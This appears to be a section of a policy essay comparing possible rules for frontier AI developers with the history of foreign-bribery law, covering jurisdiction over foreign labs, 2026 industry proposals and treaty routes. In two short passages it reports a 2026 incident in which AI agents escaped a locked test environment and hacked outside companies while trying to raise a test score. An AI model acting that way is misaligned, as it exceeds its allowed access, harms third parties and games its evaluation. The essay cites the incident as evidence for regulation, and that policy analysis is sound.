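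Restricting one country's companies could also lead their foreign rivals to take more risks. In Arbatskaya and Mialon's model of bribery, a law that handicaps the favourite makes the contest closer, so the other company tries harder. A Chinese developer that saw the American lead shrinking might similarly cut its own safety testing to catch up, or it might relax because its rivals had slowed down. It is hard to say which is more likely, but the bribery studies found that companies outside the treaty paid more bribes when its members paid fewer.

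### Ways to bind foreign developers

Prosecutors made the FCPA fairer to American companies by also charging foreign ones, mostly using their New York stock listings as the basis for jurisdiction. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe a similar sequence in technology law. A government regulates conduct on its own territory, some companies move the conduct elsewhere, and the government then extends its rules to foreign conduct. They think companies can move digital services cheaply but seldom do, partly because they expect governments to respond. The United States could extend its rules to foreign AI developers that rely on American chips, cloud computing, capital markets or customers.

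Chips are probably the strongest source of leverage. The United States could require foreign buyers of advanced chips to accept the same testing and security duties as American developers. This might work well with a Gulf state, which needs the chips and would struggle to replace them. It would work badly with China, because the United States cannot offer Chinese developers its best chips as a reward for testing while withholding them for security reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants both export controls and coordination with China on safety, so American negotiators would have to offer something else.

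American cloud companies, which run many of the largest data centres abroad, could refuse to host a large training run unless the customer met the duty. This would affect European and Gulf developers, but a Chinese developer could use a Chinese data centre.

Most American bribery cases against foreign companies relied on the companies' use of US capital markets, but that would be a poor basis for jurisdiction over AI companies. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, which makes it an issuer under the FCPA, but a Chinese developer can raise money at home and never list in New York. Even the Chinese companies that did list there seldom faced FCPA cases.

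Finally, the United States could cut off any developer that ignored the duty from American customers. The EU AI Act already works much this way. But an American company can download an open-weight model without buying anything from its developer. The government could forbid American companies to use such models, but that would deprive them of a cheap tool, and the government would have trouble finding out what they ran on their own computers.

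These levers would reach developers in allied countries and in states that need American chips, and would reach Chinese developers least. American bribery prosecutors had the same difficulty with companies from outside the treaty. That mattered less for bribery because the prosecutors could charge European and Japanese companies, which were important rivals of American ones. In frontier AI, the most important foreign rivals are Chinese developers, and the United States can hardly reach them. Binding them would probably require an agreement with China.

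### How an AI treaty would differ from the bribery treaty

| | Foreign bribery | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| States that matter most | About thirty, mostly rich exporters | The United States and China, then states that host data centres |
| Is the conduct illegal where it happens? | Almost everywhere | Hardly anywhere |
| What outsiders can see | Very little, often years later | Large training runs, but not how a company tests or uses its models |
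| Relations between the main states | Mostly allies competing for contracts | Military rivals |
| Time | Twenty years from the first ban to the treaty | New models within months |

Two governments can negotiate more easily than thirty, but either one can block an agreement. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention could take effect without France or Italy, whereas an AI treaty without China would leave out the country whose developers the Americans most wanted to bind. Smaller states would matter too. Lancieri and colleagues describe how companies can share the gains from light regulation with the country that offers it, citing Ireland's low taxes and light rules. A state with cheap electricity could make AI developers a similar offer.

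The negotiators of the bribery treaty did not have to persuade host states that bribery was wrong. There is no similar agreement about AI, since few governments forbid companies to use untested models. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. They derive it from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious and irreversible harm. If governments accepted this, a home state could say it was only carrying out a duty the host state shared. But lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. A general duty to regulate also wouldn't specify which tests a government should require, or create a crime for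 its police to investigate.

A government can detect a frontier training run more easily than a bribe, because the run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. But checking whether a developer obeyed a 60-day wait is much harder. If staff began to use the model on day 20, only people inside the company would know. Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic has begun to do. Even then, the public may not learn everything the evaluators find. Byrne told the British prime minister at a hearing that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). China would presumably be even less willing to let foreigners watch its developers, and the United States would not want Chinese inspectors inside Anthropic.

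The precedent is weakest on security. France and the United States were commercial rivals, but neither feared that the other would turn a contract won by bribery into a military threat. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. American officials who agree with him are unlikely to accept a limit they cannot verify. US-Soviet arms-control treaties may be a better guide here than the OECD's work on bribery.

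A delay as long as the twenty years between the FCPA and the treaty could be another serious difficulty for AI, since it would cover forty generations of models if each takes six months. But most of that delay came from governments' reluctance rather than from drafting. Most OECD members did not want a treaty at first, and corruption scandals at home did much to change their minds. Once they had settled their main dispute in May 1997, they finished the text in about six months.

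Scandals may come sooner in AI. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. In November, hackers attacked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and the prime minister said the attack's speed and nature suggested they had used AI tools.

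### What developers asked for in 2026

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading American developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

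This reverses the order governments followed with bribery. Congress banned it first, and the system for checking whether other countries enforced their own bans came more than twenty years later. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that unless companies and governments prepare in advance, they will fail to coordinate or will coordinate by much worse means. The argument seems right for an international wait, which governments will not trust until they can verify it. It applies less to duties such as testing and incident reporting, which a home state can enforce on its own companies with ordinary records.

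Amodei asked for more in September. He proposed evaluators inside companies, joint work by democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI, and coordination with China. Later that month, the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. His November essay sets out five principles for legislation, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, summarises:

- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model from the start of training or internal use.
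- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models. A government could block a training run as well as a release.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do.
- Developers would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next.
- A qualified agency would hold back models that reached certain levels of ability without matching safeguards.

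Amodei intends these principles for American states and foreign governments as well as Congress, and he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Much of the list resembles the duty that a home country could impose on its companies wherever they train. The power to block training goes well beyond anything in the FCPA, and Parekh compares it to a licence to train. Since developers can train in the Gulf, the power would be much weaker if it covered only training in the United States.

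OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would raise the limits only after proving that their safeguards work. Parekh notes that they don't specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI's proposal is therefore closer to the OECD's unenforced principle of 1976, while Amodei's is closer to the FCPA.

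#### The criticism

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from smaller ones. He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but small companies making custom models cannot. He is right about fixed costs, but a law can exempt small companies, as the three American state laws largely do with a revenue threshold. The drawback is that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that users can download and customise, as VandeHei and Allen report.

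Others doubt the company's motives. Scientific American reported that Anthropic had earlier called for a slowdown just days after confidentially filing to go public, and that sceptics read such warnings as business strategy. Self-interest is a good reason to examine a proposal's details, but the history of bribery law suggests that it does not make the proposal bad. General Electric lobbied for the OECD treaty because it wanted its rivals to obey the rules it already had to obey.

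The politics are less promising. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Sacks had already said in September that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, and their party will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump could veto the bill.

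### Where governments could negotiate

#### Between Washington and Beijing

The shortest route is a direct agreement between the United States and China. Before talks on AI between the two governments in September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to discuss slowing development. That month the White House announced steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed.

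A hotline is a much smaller step than a treaty, but it could help lead to one. Incident reports would give each government some evidence of the other's problems without requiring either to slow down or admit inspectors. The OECD's members also began modestly, comparing their bribery laws before agreeing to change them.

#### The G20 and the "Manchester Compact"

In 2027, Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and India. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails: people can control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check them, and AI serves the public good. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind,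 has endorsed Burnham's call for a global pact.

The G20 has members that the OECD lacks, but it works by consensus and has no permanent staff to check whether members keep their promises. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, Burnham told the United Nations in September that he wanted a single set of global standards, hours after Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence. The leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027 (Barker 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*), and developers may have built several more generations of models by then.

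A compact that said only that humans must stay in control would attract more signatures, but it would impose no specific duties. A more useful minimum might be for each government to promise to make its own developers report serious incidents, wherever they happen. This would copy the "collective unilateralism" of the bribery treaty.

#### The OECD and the Council of Europe

The OECD has the best existing review system for this purpose, since members could adapt its bribery reviews to AI. It also adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI in 2019. Its first recommendation on bribery, in 1994, came only three years before the Anti-Bribery Convention, but by then several European governments had domestic reasons to want a treaty.

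China's absence would seriously weaken an OECD treaty on frontier AI. The bribery treaty could work without China in 1997 because most of the companies that could pay large bribes belonged to OECD countries. An AI treaty would mostly bind American developers, including Google DeepMind through its American parent. It would cover few rivals that an American statute would not, though it would help with foreign data centres, evidence, and developers that move to Europe.

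The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted a binding convention on AI in 2024. Druzin and colleagues point out that the drafters deliberately kept its principles general, and that the convention does not specifically address the risk of extinction.

#### A British law

Britain could also legislate before reaching any international agreement. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, report on a meeting of experts in Oxford about how to do this. They suggest covering companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom, and relying on foreign regulators' assurances where these are credible. Britain would keep the power to act directly in emergencies.

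In October 2026 the British government proposed a new clause for a cybersecurity bill that would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world and inspect and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The clause bases jurisdiction on effects, which suits Britain better than nationality because most frontier developers are foreign. Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists powers that British law lacks, including powers to demand access to models, require incident reports and stop dangerous development. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes the government as struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

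A British inspector examining an American AI developer would face the difficulties that American bribery investigators faced abroad. The developer would probably cooperate to keep its British customers, but the US government might object. If the United States imposed its own testing duty, Britain could accept the American tests instead of demanding its own, and the two governments would have less to disagree about. A home-state law would therefore help other governments that want to regulate the same companies, even before a treaty exists.

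### Act first, wait for a treaty, or do neither

Supporters of acting first have the stronger historical case. The FCPA helped bring about the bribery treaty, partly by giving General Electric and others a reason to campaign for wider rules. Some American AI developers already ask for rules that bind their rivals, so a federal duty might lead them to lobby for a treaty much sooner. Because these developers compete mostly with each other, a unilateral American law would probably cost them less than the FCPA cost aircraft makers.

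One objection is that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) survived partly because the government hardly enforced it. The law still changed how some companies behaved, but a weakly enforced 60-day wait would slow only the developers that complied. If the government did enforce the wait, the United States might lose its lead before China agreed to anything. Washington also can't count on other governments following its example, since Acorn and Allen found little evidence that American bribery cases led other governments to bring their own.

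Waiting for a treaty would avoid those losses. The Senate Finance Committee wanted to wait for one on bribery in 1975, and the argument for waiting is stronger for AI in one respect, because losing a technological lead to a military rival could matter more than losing some contracts. But the bribery negotiations of the 1970s failed despite strong US pressure, because other governments saw little to gain by agreeing. A government that has imposed no duty on its own developers may also struggle to persuade China that it is serious.

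A statute could combine the two approaches. Testing, security and incident reports, which cost relatively little, could apply to American developers immediately. A short wait could also apply immediately, then lengthen once China had adopted an equivalent that both sides could verify. Similarly, the OECD treaty took effect only after enough large exporters had ratified it. The weakness is that China could keep the wait short for American developers by refusing to sign, even when their models were dangerous.

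Opponents of any such duty argue that it would handicap the developers most likely to behave responsibly. ITIF makes a similar argument about foreign rules, reporting that American companies have paid 83 percent of all fines under the EU's data-protection law, while Chinese state-backed competitors face no comparable burden at home. The bribery research gives the general worry some support, because it found that less scrupulous companies took over some of the business that others gave up.

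ITIF's examples are a poor guide to a home-state duty, however. They concern foreign governments' rules on privacy and competition, and those governments collect the fines. A home state has much more reason to keep its own developers' costs down. The comparison with bribery also fails more basically, because a company that refuses to pay a bribe doesn't stop the official from being bribed by a competitor. If the leading developer tests its newest model, the most capable model in the world has been tested, even if a Chinese developer skips the tests on a weaker one.

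That reply holds only while American developers lead. It also won't persuade people who think, as Sacks does, that the fears about AI are overblown, since even a duty that costs little to meet is a waste if the danger is imaginary. The bribery record cannot settle that disagreement. OpenAI's disclosure in July is better evidence, because its agents broke out of a locked environment even though the company had strong commercial reasons to contain them.
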